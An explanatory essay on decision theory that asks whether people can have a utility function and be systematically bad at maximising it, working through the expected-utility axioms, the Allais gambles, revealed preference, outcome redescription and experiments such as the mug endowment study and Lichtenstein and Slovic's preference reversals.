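# Can humans have a utility function and be systematically bad at maximising it?

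## What is a utility function, and why does failing to maximise one look contradictory?

A utility function assigns numbers to outcomes, with higher numbers for preferred outcomes. Economists, philosophers and psychologists use utility functions to describe what people want, and to predict or criticise what they choose. The modern idea rests on representation theorems, which are proofs that anyone whose preferences obey certain rules, called axioms, can be described as maximising a utility function. People break these rules, often in ways that experimenters can predict. Many writers still describe people as having a utility function that they maximise badly, and it isn't obvious that this description makes sense. Building a small utility function from scratch is the easiest way to see the difficulty.

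### Putting numbers on preferences

Someone prefers tea to coffee if they consider tea more desirable or choiceworthy. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) uses "prefer" in roughly this sense, though some economists use it to mean that the person chooses tea, or would choose it, when both are available.

If someone can rank every option on a finite list, ties included, without going round in a circle, it is easy to turn the ranking into numbers. *Rationality, Preferences, and Utility Theory*, a textbook chapter on economists' models of choice, suggests writing the options on lined paper, with better ones on higher rows and ties on the same row, then numbering the rows in any way that gives higher rows higher numbers. The result is an ordinal utility function. Only the order of the numbers matters, so 3, 2, 1 describes a ranking of three options just as well as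 1,000, 2, −7.

Ordinal numbers stop being useful when options involve chance. Decision theorists use the word "lottery" for an option with several possible outcomes, each with a known probability. A lottery's expected utility is the average of its outcomes' utilities, weighted by their probabilities. These averages are meaningless if the utilities are only ordinal. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, an even chance of outcomes numbered 2 and 4 averages 3, while an even chance of outcomes numbered 0 and 5 averages 2.5. Changing the 5 to a 10 keeps the four outcomes in the same order but raises the second lottery's average to 5, so it now ranks above the first.

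Frank Ramsey proposed a remedy in 1926, and John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern worked it out in 1944. They measured how much someone likes an outcome by the gamble they would accept in its place. Suppose Ana prefers a piano to a bicycle and a bicycle to an umbrella. We assign a utility of 1 to the piano, her best outcome, and 0 to the umbrella, her worst. She then chooses between the bicycle for certain and a lottery that gives her the piano with some probability and the umbrella otherwise. If the chance of the piano is 95%, she takes the lottery, and if it is 10%, she takes the bicycle. Somewhere in between she is indifferent, say at 60%. The lottery's expected utility is then 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 0 = 0.6. Since she likes the bicycle just as much, its utility is also 0.6.

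We can use these three numbers to predict choices that Ana has not yet made. A lottery with a 50% chance of the piano, a 30% chance of the bicycle and a 20% chance of the umbrella has an expected utility of 0.5 + 0.18 + 0 = 0.68. This is more than the bicycle's 0.6, so the numbers imply that she will prefer the lottery to getting the bicycle for certain, and they do not describe her correctly if she doesn't.

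The 1 and the 0 at the ends of the scale were arbitrary. If we multiply all three utilities by 50 and add 10, the piano comes out at 60, the bicycle at 40 and the umbrella at 10. The mixed lottery then scores 44, still above the bicycle, and no comparison between any two lotteries changes. Squaring the original numbers keeps the prizes in order, at 1, 0.36 and 0, but it puts the 60% chance of the piano (0.6) well above the bicycle (0.36), when Ana is indifferent between them. So the function is unique except for its unit and its zero point, and *Rationality, Preferences, and Utility Theory* compares it to temperature on the centigrade and Fahrenheit scales. The relative sizes of the gaps stay the same when the scale changes. For Ana, the step from umbrella to bicycle is one and a half times the step from bicycle to piano. These utilities can't be compared between people, because a neighbour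 could also put the bicycle at 0.6 while caring far less than Ana does about which prize they get.

### The four axioms and what they prove

So far we have assumed that Ana judges lotteries by their expected utility. Von Neumann and Morgenstern derived this from four conditions on her preferences, none of which involves utility.

Completeness requires that, for any two lotteries, she either prefers one or is indifferent. Transitivity requires that if she likes A at least as much as B, and B at least as much as C, she likes A at least as much as C. Continuity requires that if she ranks A above B and B above C, some lottery between A and C is exactly as good to her as B. Independence, which matters most for what follows, requires that if she likes A at least as much as B, she also likes "A with probability p, otherwise C" at least as much as "B with probability p, otherwise C", whatever C is.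 The part that two lotteries have in common should not affect her preference between them. Some presentations, including the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bounded Rationality*, combine completeness and transitivity into a single axiom and so list three. The four axioms also rely on a technical assumption that a lottery whose prizes are lottery tickets is no better or worse than the one-stage lottery with the same overall chances.

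Theorists usually present the axioms as requirements of rationality, but some are easier to defend than others. The money pump argument supports transitivity. Someone who prefers A to B, B to C and C to A should be willing to pay a little for each swap round the circle, and ends up with what they started with, minus the fees. Completeness is more doubtful, because it isn't clear that a sensible person must be able to rank two more people learning to read against two more people reaching the age of sixty. Continuity implies that a person would accept some risk of death for $10. Many people object to this, although, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, the same people would cross a road to pick up a $10 note.

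By the theorem, if a person's preferences over lotteries satisfy the four axioms, then there is a utility function, unique up to scale and zero point, such that the person always prefers the lottery with the higher expected utility. Conversely, if there is such a function, the person's preferences satisfy the axioms.

Ana's prizes show roughly why it works. Continuity guarantees that she likes each prize exactly as much as some chance of the piano, with the umbrella otherwise. For the bicycle, that chance is 60%. Independence means that she can swap the bicycle for this equivalent inside any larger lottery without changing how much she likes the whole. Suppose a lottery gives her a 50% chance of the piano, 30% of the bicycle and 20% of the umbrella. After the swap, only the piano and the umbrella are left, and her chance of the piano is 50% + (30% × 60%) = 68%. Every lottery over the three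 prizes can be reduced in this way to a single chance of the piano, which is the lottery's expected utility, and she prefers whichever lottery has the higher chance.

### The Allais gambles

Over lunch at a symposium in Paris in May 1952, the French economist Maurice Allais put two hypothetical choices to the statistician Leonard Savage (Dietrich, Staras and Sugden, 2020, *Savage's response to Allais as Broomean reasoning*). Savage was there to present his axioms for rational choice, and his answers broke one of them. He later set out the choices in dollars.

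In Situation 1 the options, as Savage (1972), in *Foundations of Statistics*, gives them, are these:

- Gamble 1: $500,000 for certain.
- Gamble 2: $2,500,000 with probability 0.1, $500,000 with probability 0.89, and nothing with probability 0.01.

In Situation 2 they are:

- Gamble 3: $500,000 with probability 0.11, and nothing with probability 0.89.
- Gamble 4: $2,500,000 with probability 0.1, and nothing with probability 0.9.

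Many people prefer Gamble 1 to Gamble 2 and also prefer Gamble 4 to Gamble 3. Savage thought these preferences were easy to understand. Gamble 1 guarantees half a million dollars, and the chance of a much bigger fortune does not seem to make up for even a small risk of ending up with nothing. Gambles 3 and 4 offer nearly equal chances of winning, so the bigger prize looks better.

Now try to find a utility function for money that fits both preferences. Write u(500,000) for the utility of winning $500,000, and u(0) for the utility of winning nothing. Preferring Gamble 1 to Gamble 2 requires

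u(500,000) > 0.1 u(2,500,000) + 0.89 u(500,000) + 0.01 u(0).

Subtracting 0.89 u(500,000) from both sides leaves

0.11 u(500,000) > 0.1 u(2,500,000) + 0.01 u(0).

Preferring Gamble 4 to Gamble 3 requires

0.1 u(2,500,000) + 0.9 u(0) > 0.11 u(500,000) + 0.89 u(0),

and subtracting 0.89 u(0) from both sides leaves

0.1 u(2,500,000) + 0.01 u(0) > 0.11 u(500,000).

This is the earlier inequality reversed, so no three numbers can satisfy both, however much the person cares about money and however cautious they are. For example, if u(0) is 0 and u(2,500,000) is 1, someone whose u(500,000) is above 10/11 (about 0.91) should take Gambles 1 and 3, and someone whose u(500,000) is below it should take Gambles 2 and 4. No value of u(500,000) makes Gamble 1 better than Gamble 2 and also Gamble 4 better than Gamble 3.

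The choices violate the independence axiom, as Savage showed by laying out the gambles as a draw from a hundred numbered tickets.

| | Ticket 1 | Tickets 2–11 | Tickets 12–100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gamble 1 | $500,000 | $500,000 | $500,000 |
| Gamble 2 | nothing | $2,500,000 | $500,000 |
| Gamble 3 | $500,000 | $500,000 | nothing |
| Gamble 4 | nothing | $2,500,000 | nothing |

Within each situation, tickets 12 to 100 pay the same whichever gamble the person picks, so by independence they should not affect the choice. Without those tickets, Gamble 1 is identical to Gamble 3, and Gamble 2 is identical to Gamble 4.

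No function over amounts of money has an expected value that yields both preferences. An ordinal function over the four gambles does exist, since numbering them 4, 3, 1 and 2 in the order of the table reproduces both preferences. The result also depends on describing the outcomes only as amounts of money. A theorist could escape the contradiction by counting "nothing, after turning down a certain $500,000" as a different outcome from plain "nothing", but the theory would then rule out less. Finally, the result concerns preferences that someone holds at one time. A person who picks Gamble 1 in spring and Gamble 4 in autumn may have changed their mind about money.

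### The puzzle

Suppose Ben holds both of the Allais preferences at once. If he has a utility function for money, one of his two choices fails to maximise it, but which one depends on what $500,000 is worth to him. If it is worth 0.95, he goes wrong in Situation 2, where Gamble 3 scores 0.1045 and Gamble 4 only 0.1. If it is worth 0.6, he goes wrong in Situation 1, where Gamble 2 scores 0.634 and the certain sum only 0.6. We were supposed to use the theorem to derive this value from his preferences, but they imply that it is both above and below 10/11. If a utility function is something a theorist derives from consistent preferences, then an inconsistent person has no utility function to be bad at maximising.

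In *Decision Theory*, the philosopher Lara Buchak finds the same difficulty in the advice "maximise expected utility", which has two readings. It can mean "given your utility function, maximise its expectation", or it can mean "be such that there is some utility function whose expectation you maximise". Obeying the axioms is equivalent only to following the second. Ben fails to follow the second, but he could do that without having any utility function at all. Buchak notes that someone can fail to follow the first only if they count as having a utility function that they don't maximise. The claim that humans are bad at maximising their utility functions requires this stronger kind of failure.

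The theorem rules out having a utility function and being systematically bad at maximising it only on one understanding of what it is to have a utility function. It gives conditions under which a person's preferences can be described in a certain way. If Ana satisfies the axioms, a function with the right properties exists as a mathematical object, but she need not know it or be able to calculate it, and nothing in her brain need resemble it. She might follow habits that happen to produce consistent preferences. Ben breaks independence, so no utility function over money describes all his preferences among these gambles. The axioms don't settle whether something inside him still registers how much he wants $500,000 but gets distorted before he makes a choice.

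### Three senses of having a utility function

So the word "have" is doing a good deal of work, and people use it in at least three senses.

In the representational sense, a person has a utility function if their preferences or choices can be described as maximising it. The theorem directly supports this sense. It fits the view Buchak calls formalism, which holds that utility doesn't refer to anything real and is just a convenient way to write preferences down. Ana has a utility function in this sense. Ben has none over these gambles, though he may have one over a smaller set of choices where his preferences are consistent.

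In the psychological sense, a person has a utility function if something in their mind or brain plays the role of one in producing their choices, perhaps imperfectly. This idea is older than the theorems. In 1738 the mathematician Daniel Bernoulli imagined a pauper who comes by a lottery ticket that is equally likely to pay 20,000 ducats or nothing, and asked whether the man would be foolish to sell it for 9,000, although its average payout is 10,000. Bernoulli thought not, because money has a "moral worth" to its owner that grows more slowly than the sum itself. A person could fail to maximise moral worth in this sense, because it exists independently of their choices. Savage found it "mystical" to talk of such a quantity apart from probability and then to assume that its expected value guides choice. But not all psychological accounts of utility share Bernoulli's picture. Buchak uses the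 term "psychological realism" for any view on which utility corresponds to something real in the mind, such as strength of desire. That includes functionalist views, on which something counts as utility partly because of the role it plays in a person's preferences.

In the idealised sense, a person's utility function describes the preferences they would have after correct reasoning or reflection. Much of the economics behind public policies that "nudge" people towards better decisions depends on something like this. Dietrich and colleagues describe how economists in that field attribute latent preferences to people, meaning the preferences their choices would reveal if they made no errors. Buchak arrives at a similar idea from the philosophy of mind. Someone who usually takes an umbrella when rain is at least 50% likely, but leaves it at home one day when rain is almost certain, still seems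 to mind getting wet more than carrying an umbrella. Buchak proposes finding the consistent set of preferences closest to the person's actual ones and inferring their desires from that set.

The closest consistent set of preferences is easy to identify for the forgetful umbrella-carrier, because there is only one lapse in a long record. It is harder to identify for Ben, because reversing either his preference between Gambles 1 and 2 or his preference between Gambles 3 and 4 would make him consistent. Each option changes one preference, so counting changes can't decide between them. Buchak allows that "closest" could instead mean preserving the values Ben would endorse when clear-headed, or fitting best with other facts about his psychology, such as what he says.

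## What does it mean to say that someone maximises utility?

"Maximise" can mean trying to get as much of something as possible. A shopkeeper can maximise her profits in this sense and do it badly. The word can also mean succeeding. In that sense, she maximised her profits last year if no other prices would have earned her more, even if she set hers by copying the shop next door. Economists often use the word in a third sense, to mean that an observer can give each option a number so that the person always picks the available option with the highest number. Much of the argument about whether people maximise utility comes from switching between these meanings.

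### Trying and succeeding

Suppose Cleo, a beginner at chess, wants to win but usually loses her queen early on. We can't tell from her moves alone that she wants to win, because a father who wants his small daughter to beat him might play the same moves. But if a friend points out the threat to the queen, Cleo moves it, while the father leaves his to be taken. Cleo is also annoyed when she loses, and looks up where she went wrong. Once this sort of evidence shows us that she wants to win, we can judge her moves by that goal, and a stronger player can tell her which ones lost her the game.

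People can also succeed without trying. Rubinstein and Salant (2008), in *Some Thoughts on the Principle of Revealed Preference*, describe someone who receives the files of two job candidates, A and B, in an alphabetical pile, and chooses A because he likes whatever is on top. He hasn't read the files, but an observer might conclude that he thinks A is the better candidate. If A is better, he has picked the better candidate by accident.

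Their other example is more extreme. A man has a clear notion of utility that expresses his desires, and we can measure it with an "ultimate happiness measure". But he always behaves as if he were minimising it, because of some fault in his "operating system" or a badly chosen rule of thumb. Suppose three holidays are worth 10, 6 and 1 to him. He takes the one worth 6 over the one worth 10, and the one worth 1 over either. If we put a minus sign in front of each number, he always picks the highest. His choices are consistent, so an economist could describe him as maximising a utility function, even though his choices are the worst possible according to the function that expresses what he wants. Rubinstein and Salant call the ranking in his mind his "mental preferences" and the ranking that fits his choices his "behavioural preferences". The example is coherent, but it relies on a happiness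 measure that nobody has, so it doesn't tell us whether any real person is like this.

Even "choosing the best" can mean two things. In *Maximization and the Act of Choice* (1997), the economist Amartya Sen used "optimising" for choosing an option that is at least as good as every other, and "maximising" for choosing an option when no other is better. The two are the same for anyone who can compare all their options, but they differ for Buridan's ass, which, in the old story, starves between two haystacks because it can't decide which is better. If the ass really can't compare the haystacks, neither is at least as good as the other, so it has no optimal choice. But it would maximise in Sen's sense by eating either one, because the other haystack isn't better and starving is worse.

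Someone with a gap like this in their preferences has no utility function in the representational sense, because any two numbers we gave the haystacks would either put one above the other or make them equal. But they choose sensibly if they take one and eat. So people don't necessarily choose badly just because no utility function represents their preferences.

### Reading the numbers off the choices

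In the theory of revealed preference, which economists trace to a 1938 paper by Paul Samuelson, economists assign utility numbers based on what people choose. In an example from Econlib (2013), a shopper can have either four oranges and no apples, or two oranges and one apple. When she takes the four oranges, the economist concludes that she prefers them, at least on this trip, and gives them the higher number, whatever her reasons. If she had chosen the other option, the economist would have given it the higher number, so neither choice could have been a mistake. If this is all we mean by utility, being bad at maximising it is a contradiction.

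A series of choices can still fail to fit any ranking if we hold the list of options fixed. Rubinstein and Salant's condition, for a person who picks one option from each menu, is that their pick must stay the same when other options are removed from the menu. Someone who picks tea when the menu is tea, coffee and cocoa, but coffee when the menu is tea and coffee, breaks this condition, and no ranking fits both choices. But we can't say that this person maximises badly, because in the revealed-preference sense, people either have a utility function and maximise it perfectly or don't have one.

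A person who breaks the condition also need not be choosing at random. Rubinstein and Salant imagine a traveller who crosses off any resort that has fewer stars and a higher price than another on the list, then applies a more complicated rule to the rest. Suppose resort B has more stars and a lower price than resort C, and under the more complicated rule he prefers A to B and C to A. If the list has all three, he crosses off C and picks A. If it has only A and C, he picks C. No single ranking fits, but an economist who saw enough of his choices could work out a two-stage procedure that does, without saying anything about mistakes.

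Some philosophers define preference by what a person is disposed to choose. In *Rational choice*, a person prefers A to B if she is disposed to take A when B is the only alternative. A person could then occasionally fail to choose what she prefers, but not systematically. Ana, who is disposed to take the piano over the bicycle, might tick the wrong box one day. But if she ticks "bicycle" whenever she faces this choice, she is disposed to take the bicycle, so by this definition she prefers it.

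### The causal utility fallacy

If we derive utilities from a person's preferences, we can't then use those utilities to explain the preferences. In *Games and Decisions* (1957), R. Duncan Luce and Howard Raiffa warned against saying that someone prefers A to B because A has the higher utility, since we gave A the higher utility because the person prefers it. The game theorist Ken Binmore calls this mistake the "causal utility fallacy" in *Rational Decisions* (2009). Similarly, a football team's league position is a result of its wins and doesn't explain them, though it still helps predict who will win the next match.

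Expected utility doesn't explain people's preferences for gambles, because the utilities are themselves derived from preferences, as Ana's 0.6 for the bicycle was. This is easy to miss, and according to *Consequentialism and Preference Formation in Economics and Game Theory* (2017), students tend to miss it when they first meet expected utility. They calculate the utility of a coin toss for $100 by adding half the utility of $100 to half the utility of nothing, and feel that they have found out why someone likes the coin toss. We can only use the sum to work out what else a person must prefer if they obey the axioms.

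The fallacy is to treat the utility numbers as causes, but preferences themselves might still be causes. *Rationality, Preferences, and Utility Theory* treats them as subjective states that combine with beliefs to cause choices. On that view, "Ana took the piano because she prefers it" can be a true explanation, while "because its utility is 1" only repeats the preference on a scale we made up. If utility is instead a quantity in the mind, as Daniel Bernoulli thought, then "she chose it because it had more utility" is a hypothesis about how she makes decisions, which may be false but isn't fallacious.

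Binmore (2011), in *Jeremy Bentham*, agrees that people care about pleasure, money, staying out of jail and much else, but he thinks economists do better not to speculate about what goes on in people's heads. On his account, utility theory is purely descriptive, and we can use it only to show that someone who did one thing in the past and now plans to do another is being inconsistent. He accepts that people are less consistent than many economists suppose, and that the theory doesn't predict the behaviour of laboratory subjects very well, though he thinks its rivals do no better.

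Rubinstein and Salant doubt that economists can keep to this, because economists also want to say when people are better off. One of their examples is a game that we can think of as two friends trying to meet at one of two cafés. Both would most like to meet at the first café, would settle for the second, and would hate to miss each other. Each friend's choices can reveal that they want to go wherever the other is going. But no choice in the game can reveal that they would rather meet at the first café than at the second, because neither friend controls where the other goes. We can still say that they would be better off meeting at the first, because they prefer it.

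Defenders of the descriptive view often appeal to Milton Friedman's billiard player. In a 1953 essay on method in economics, Friedman argued that we could predict an expert's shots very well by assuming he plays as if he knew the mathematics of the balls' paths and could do the calculations on the spot. Nobody thinks he really does this, and Friedman thought economists could treat firms as maximisers in the same way. But we already know what the billiard player is trying to do. We can use the formulas to work out which shots will pocket the ball, and a beginner who can't make those shots is bad at billiards. If we instead inferred each player's aim from where the balls ended up, we would have to count every player as an expert.

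### Does everyone maximise something?

In online debates about human rationality, some people argue that everyone has a utility function, whatever they do. The simplest way to prove this is to give every outcome the same utility, so that whatever a person picks is tied for the highest. A less trivial way is to assign a utility of 1 to whatever the person actually does and 0 to everything else. This works even for Ben and his Allais preferences, because each choice he makes gets a utility of 1. It also works for a rock, which gets 1 for lying still and 0 for moving.

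Critics call this the "Texas sharpshooter" utility function, after the man who fires at a barn and then paints a target around the bullet hole. Nobody can calculate it until the person has acted, so it can't help the person choose or help an observer predict the choice.

The defenders answer that if a computer could simulate a person, we could build a machine that runs the simulation, gives the simulated action a 1 and all the others a 0, and then performs the action with the highest number. The machine would behave just like the person, and it would choose by comparing utilities. The critics reply that the simulation settles what the machine will do before it assigns any numbers, so we could remove the numbering step without changing its behaviour. Such a machine is possible and fits the defenders' definition, but it can predict what the person will do only because it contains a copy of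 the person.

The defenders also say that such a general notion is useful because it lets us compare very different agents, such as people and machines, in a single framework. A common framework would be useful, but the ones and zeros don't help us compare anything. If a miser gets 1 for keeping his money and a saint gets 1 for giving it away, we learn only what each of them did. To compare what they want, we need functions that cover many choices with a few stable values, such as how much each cares about money. Some defenders accept this and suggest favouring the simpler functions that fit. But then "people maximise utility" is no longer true by definition. If the only function that fits someone needs a special entry for a single action, such as a wish to sneeze at 3.15 last Tuesday, then maximisation describes them poorly.

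The forum post *Applying utility functions to humans considered harmful* makes a similar point. Its author grants that an "insanely complex" function could in principle model a person's preferences, but asks whether this is the most useful model when so many others are possible. One commenter replied that economists can predict a good deal with very simple functions, for example that people buy less of something when its price goes up. The author agreed that treating people as having utility functions is useful in some situations, as long as we remember it is a simplification.

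We can also rule out the trivial function by insisting that utilities belong to outcomes. In the comments on a second post, *Humans don’t generally have utility functions*, one commenter claimed that a utility function can closely model the actions of any computable agent. Another answered that this requires either making the agent indifferent between all outcomes or attaching extra payoffs to actions. The first commenter protested that agents have to assign utilities to their actions to choose between them. They do, but in standard decision theory they calculate those from the utilities of the outcomes, and an outcome keeps its utility from one choice to the next. Ana's bicycle is worth 0.6 in every lottery that includes it, which is why we could predict her choices between lotteries she hadn't yet seen. If every action is assigned its own utility, independent of the outcomes, we can't use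 her past choices to predict her next one.

Attaching utilities to actions isn't always cheating, though. Some people refuse to lie whatever the consequences, and the second commenter admitted that we can only model them as maximisers if we give lying itself a payoff. This seems reasonable as long as the payoff stays roughly the same from one lie to another, because it then lets us make predictions that could be wrong.

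Others want a maximiser to respond in the right way when probabilities change. We can predict from Ana's numbers that she will switch from the bicycle to the lottery when the chance of the piano passes 60%, and an experimenter could vary the chance and check. We can't use the ones and zeros to predict what she will do at 61%, because we assign them only after she has chosen. They also don't average properly. A coin toss between an option with a utility of 1 and an option with a utility of 0 should have a utility of 0.5, but the construction only assigns 1 or 0.

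### When are two outcomes the same?

We can also make almost anyone look consistent by describing the outcomes in more detail. In *Preference purification and the inner rational agent*, Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016) discuss Joe, who chooses between cream cake and fruit in a cafeteria and takes whichever is at the front of the counter. If his options are "cake" and "fruit", he prefers cake to fruit on some days and fruit to cake on others, depending only on where the staff put them. But suppose Joe thinks of his options as "the cake at the front" and "the fruit at the back", or as "the fruit at the front" and "the cake at the back". Then there are four different options, and his preferences among them are not inconsistent.

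Infante and colleagues take this argument from the economist Michael Bacharach, who wrote that whether someone has violated a principle of rationality "depends on how we, the theorists, 'cut up the world'". Decision theory doesn't specify which things count as the same. The man with the two files is another example. An observer who describes his options as candidates will think that he prefers A, when he prefers whichever file is on top of the pile.

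Sometimes the finer description is obviously right. Binmore points out that a woman's preference between an umbrella and an ice cream may change when it starts to rain. It would be silly to call her inconsistent, because an umbrella is worth more to her on a wet day than on a sunny one. Binmore suggests treating these as different consequences, and if necessary describing them as states of mind. Critics complain that redescribing consequences like this makes the theory a tautology. He replies that he wants an uncontroversial framework, so a tautology suits him very well, although the theory then can't model everything we might like it to.

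If every difference in circumstances makes a different outcome, no one ever faces the same outcome twice and no choice can conflict with any other, which makes it hard to call any choice a mistake. The philosopher John Broome illustrated the problem in *Weighing Goods* (1991) with a man called Maurice. Maurice would rather visit Rome than go mountaineering, because mountaineering frightens him, and he would rather stay at home than visit Rome, because sightseeing bores him. But he would rather go mountaineering than stay at home, because he thinks staying at home would be cowardly. His preferences seem to go round in a circle. Maurice can reply that staying at home after turning down Rome is a different outcome from staying at home after turning down the mountains, because only the second is cowardly. If we accept this, he has four outcomes to rank, and the circle disappears.

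Broome proposed that we should count two outcomes as different only if they differ in a way that makes it rational to prefer one to the other. Maurice is then consistent if it is rational to mind staying at home more when it means backing out of a climb. Otherwise, his preferences really are circular. This defence is harder to make for Joe, because it is difficult to see why a cake's place on the counter should matter to someone who is about to eat it, unless perhaps he can't reach the back. Infante and colleagues quote a similar test from the philosopher Daniel Hausman, that a preference should not depend on factors that "ought to be irrelevant".

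Both tests require us to say what it is reasonable to care about before we can say whether someone is consistent, which many decision theorists don't want to do. Binmore follows David Hume in holding that rationality is about means, not ends, so even someone who would rather destroy the universe than scratch his finger needn't be irrational. A strict follower of Hume can hardly tell Joe that he is wrong to care where the cake is. Broome thought this was a serious problem for Hume's view, because the requirement to be consistent rules out almost nothing unless there is some limit on what people can reasonably care about.

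We could instead ask Joe what he cares about. If he says that he doesn't mind where the cake is, and is embarrassed to learn that he always takes whatever is at the front, we have some reason to count cake as one outcome and his choices as inconsistent. If he says that he likes to take what the staff have put out for him, we have some reason to count it as two. But his answers are evidence about his mind, like the evidence that Cleo wanted to win at chess, and someone who infers utilities only from choices can't use them.

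### Why opposite claims can both seem obvious

*Humans don't generally have utility functions* argues that people value a toaster more when a more expensive one is next to it, although most of them would say that adding something they won't buy makes almost no difference. The post concludes that they value the toaster more than they value the toaster. Someone who believes that everyone maximises utility can accept everything but this conclusion. They would count "toaster next to a more expensive toaster" as a separate outcome with a higher utility, and so see no contradiction.

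The two sides agree about how people shop but make different assumptions about how to list the outcomes they choose between. It seems obvious that people have no utility function if we fix a short list of outcomes in advance and ask for one function to fit every choice, but just as obvious that they maximise utility by definition if we can add to the list whenever a choice doesn't fit.

It is a mistake to defend a claim about maximising utility in one sense and then use it in another. The economist Geoffrey Hodgson distinguishes maximising payoffs from maximising utility. Many experiments have shown that people don't maximise payoffs. He thinks no experiment could refute the claim that they maximise utility, and that claim doesn't explain what causes their behaviour. Suppose a man gives his savings to strangers. We can always say that giving them away must have had the highest utility for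 him, since he did it. But we can't conclude from this that he did it for his own benefit, or that he won't regret it, because all we have done is put a number on his choice.

Even if no utility function fits Ben's choices, he may still want something and fail to get it because he chooses badly, as Cleo does when she loses her queen. People make the opposite mistake when they assume that the lack of a utility function rules this out.

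## How do people's choices depart from any single utility function?

Nobody is perfectly consistent. If Ana chooses tea over coffee nine days out of ten, and coffee on the tenth for no apparent reason, a utility function that ranks tea above coffee still describes her fairly well. Her lapse is random. A departure is systematic if an experimenter can predict its direction. In the Allais gambles, for example, most people who break the independence axiom prefer Gambles 1 and 4, and few prefer Gambles 2 and 3. If they were only careless, and equally careless in both situations, the two patterns would be about equally common.

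Experimenters usually treat the outcome of a choice as what the person takes away, such as a mug, a snack or some money, so that they can check whether any single utility function over those outcomes fits people's choices. If none fits, we still have to ask which choice is wrong, as we did with Ben.

### The price of a coffee mug

Kahneman, Knetsch and Thaler (1990), in *Experimental Tests of the Endowment Effect and the Coase Theorem*, randomly divided 77 students into three groups. They gave each of the "sellers" a coffee mug and asked whether they would sell it at each of a series of prices from $0 to $9.25. They asked the "choosers", who had no mug, whether they would rather have a mug or the money at each of the same amounts. They asked the "buyers" whether they would pay each amount for a mug with their own money. The median value of the mug was $7.12 for sellers, $3.12 for choosers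 and $2.87 for buyers.

Sellers and choosers faced the same options. At a price of $5, for example, someone in either group could leave with a mug or with $5. The typical seller would keep the mug at that price, but the typical chooser would take the money. Choosers and buyers gave similar answers, so the students seem to have minded giving up a mug more than paying for one.

The researchers also ran markets in tokens that students could exchange for a fixed amount of cash, to test whether the sellers were just haggling out of habit or didn't understand the rules. Either problem should have reduced trade in tokens as well. In four classes, students traded about 91% as many tokens as economic theory predicted, but only 31% as many mugs, pens and other goods, under the same trading rules. Repeating the markets for goods four or five times didn't close the gap.

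None of the 77 students contradicted themselves, because each belonged to only one group. But since students were assigned to groups at random, the sellers probably had much the same tastes as the choosers, and many of them would have valued the mug less if they had been choosers. This makes it hard to give the typical student a single money value for a mug.

We can't tell from the experiment which value is wrong. Infante and colleagues think it would be very hard to justify a twofold difference by how the experimenters presented the choice, but they point out that $7.12 could be too high or $3.12 too low. Kahneman and colleagues didn't think either had to be a mistake. They hypothesised that owning something really changes how much people want it, because losses matter more to them than gains of the same size.

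Some choices are easier to criticise. Infante and colleagues give the example of households choosing between energy suppliers. The energy is identical, but the tariffs are complicated, and people often fail to choose the cheapest. We can call this a mistake because we can rank the tariffs, unlike a mug and $5, by knowing only that the household would rather pay less for the same thing.

### Next week's snack

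In *Predicting Hunger*, Read and van Leeuwen (1998) offered free snacks to employees of banks, shops and other workplaces in Amsterdam. The employees chose from apples, bananas, chocolate bars, crisps and nuts, for delivery a week later. Some chose just after lunch and others late in the afternoon, when most people are hungrier. The researchers also varied whether the snack would arrive after lunch or in the late afternoon, making four groups of 50 people.

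People choosing a snack to be delivered a week later picked unhealthy ones more often if they expected to be hungry on delivery, and also if they were hungry when they chose. The first effect is sensible, but it is hard to see why being hungry one afternoon should be a reason to eat an unhealthy snack a week later. When the snack was due in the late afternoon, 39 of the 50 people who chose while hungry picked something unhealthy, compared with 27 of the 50 who chose after lunch. For snacks due after lunch, the numbers were 22 and 13.

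When the researchers came back with the snacks, they pretended not to know what people had picked the first time and let everyone choose again. About seven in ten of the 99 people who had asked for fruit now took something unhealthy, while only about one in twenty of the 101 who had asked for something unhealthy switched to fruit. Here the same people made both choices, and nearly all the changes went in the direction the researchers had predicted.

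Failure to foresee their hunger doesn't fully explain why people changed their minds. One group chose in the late afternoon for delivery in the late afternoon, so they were already about as hungry as they would be when the snack came. Most of those who had asked for fruit still changed their minds. Read and van Leeuwen compare them to smokers who promise to quit after one last cigarette. Such smokers know how strong the craving is, but expect to show more self-control later than they are showing now.

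Read and van Leeuwen describe the unhealthy snacks as "vices", which give more pleasure at first and less benefit in the long run. This suggests that the apple was the right choice and the Mars bar a lapse. But they also write that, for a choice with delayed consequences, the preferences that should count are those the person will have when the consequences arrive. By that standard, someone who asked for an apple and then wanted a Mars bar made their mistake in the first week. We need to decide between these standards before we can say who chose badly, and we can't do that by counting how many people switched.

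### Choosing one bet and putting a higher price on the other

People can also contradict themselves within an hour or so. In the first experiment of Lichtenstein and Slovic (1971), in *Reversals of Preference Between Bids and Choices in Gambling Decisions*, 173 students chose between pairs of imaginary bets. One bet in each pair was fairly safe, and the other was a long shot with a bigger prize. One pair was:

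- Safe bet: a 99% chance of winning $4, and a 1% chance of losing $1.
- Long shot: a 33% chance of winning $16, and a 67% chance of losing $2.

The two bets have almost the same average payout, $3.95 and $3.94. After about an hour of other work, the students saw each bet on its own and named the lowest price at which they would sell it. Someone with a single utility function should ask more for whichever bet they had chosen. But 127 of the students asked more for the long shot in every pair where they had chosen the safe bet. The opposite reversal, choosing the long shot and asking more for the safe bet, was rare, and 144 students never made it.

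Lichtenstein and Slovic tested whether carelessness alone could produce these results. In their model, a student truly prefers the safe bet with probability p, and reports the wrong preference at one fixed rate when choosing and another when pricing. The students' answers imply that p(1 − p) is 0.295, which is impossible because it can't be more than 0.25, its value when p is one half. If p were one half, the two kinds of reversal would be equally common, whatever the error rates, but the predicted reversal made up 42.5% of the responses and the opposite one 3.1%.

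The psychologists proposed that people price a bet by starting from the prize and adjusting downwards, but not by enough when the chance of winning is small. When people choose between two bets, they have no such starting point and can compare the odds directly. In a second experiment, with 49 pairs of bets, the relative size of the prizes affected which bet people priced higher but not which they chose, while the relative size of the possible losses affected their choices but not their prices. One participant in a third experiment, who had asked a high price for a long shot, said he had looked at the odds when choosing but had thought about the size of the prize when pricing.

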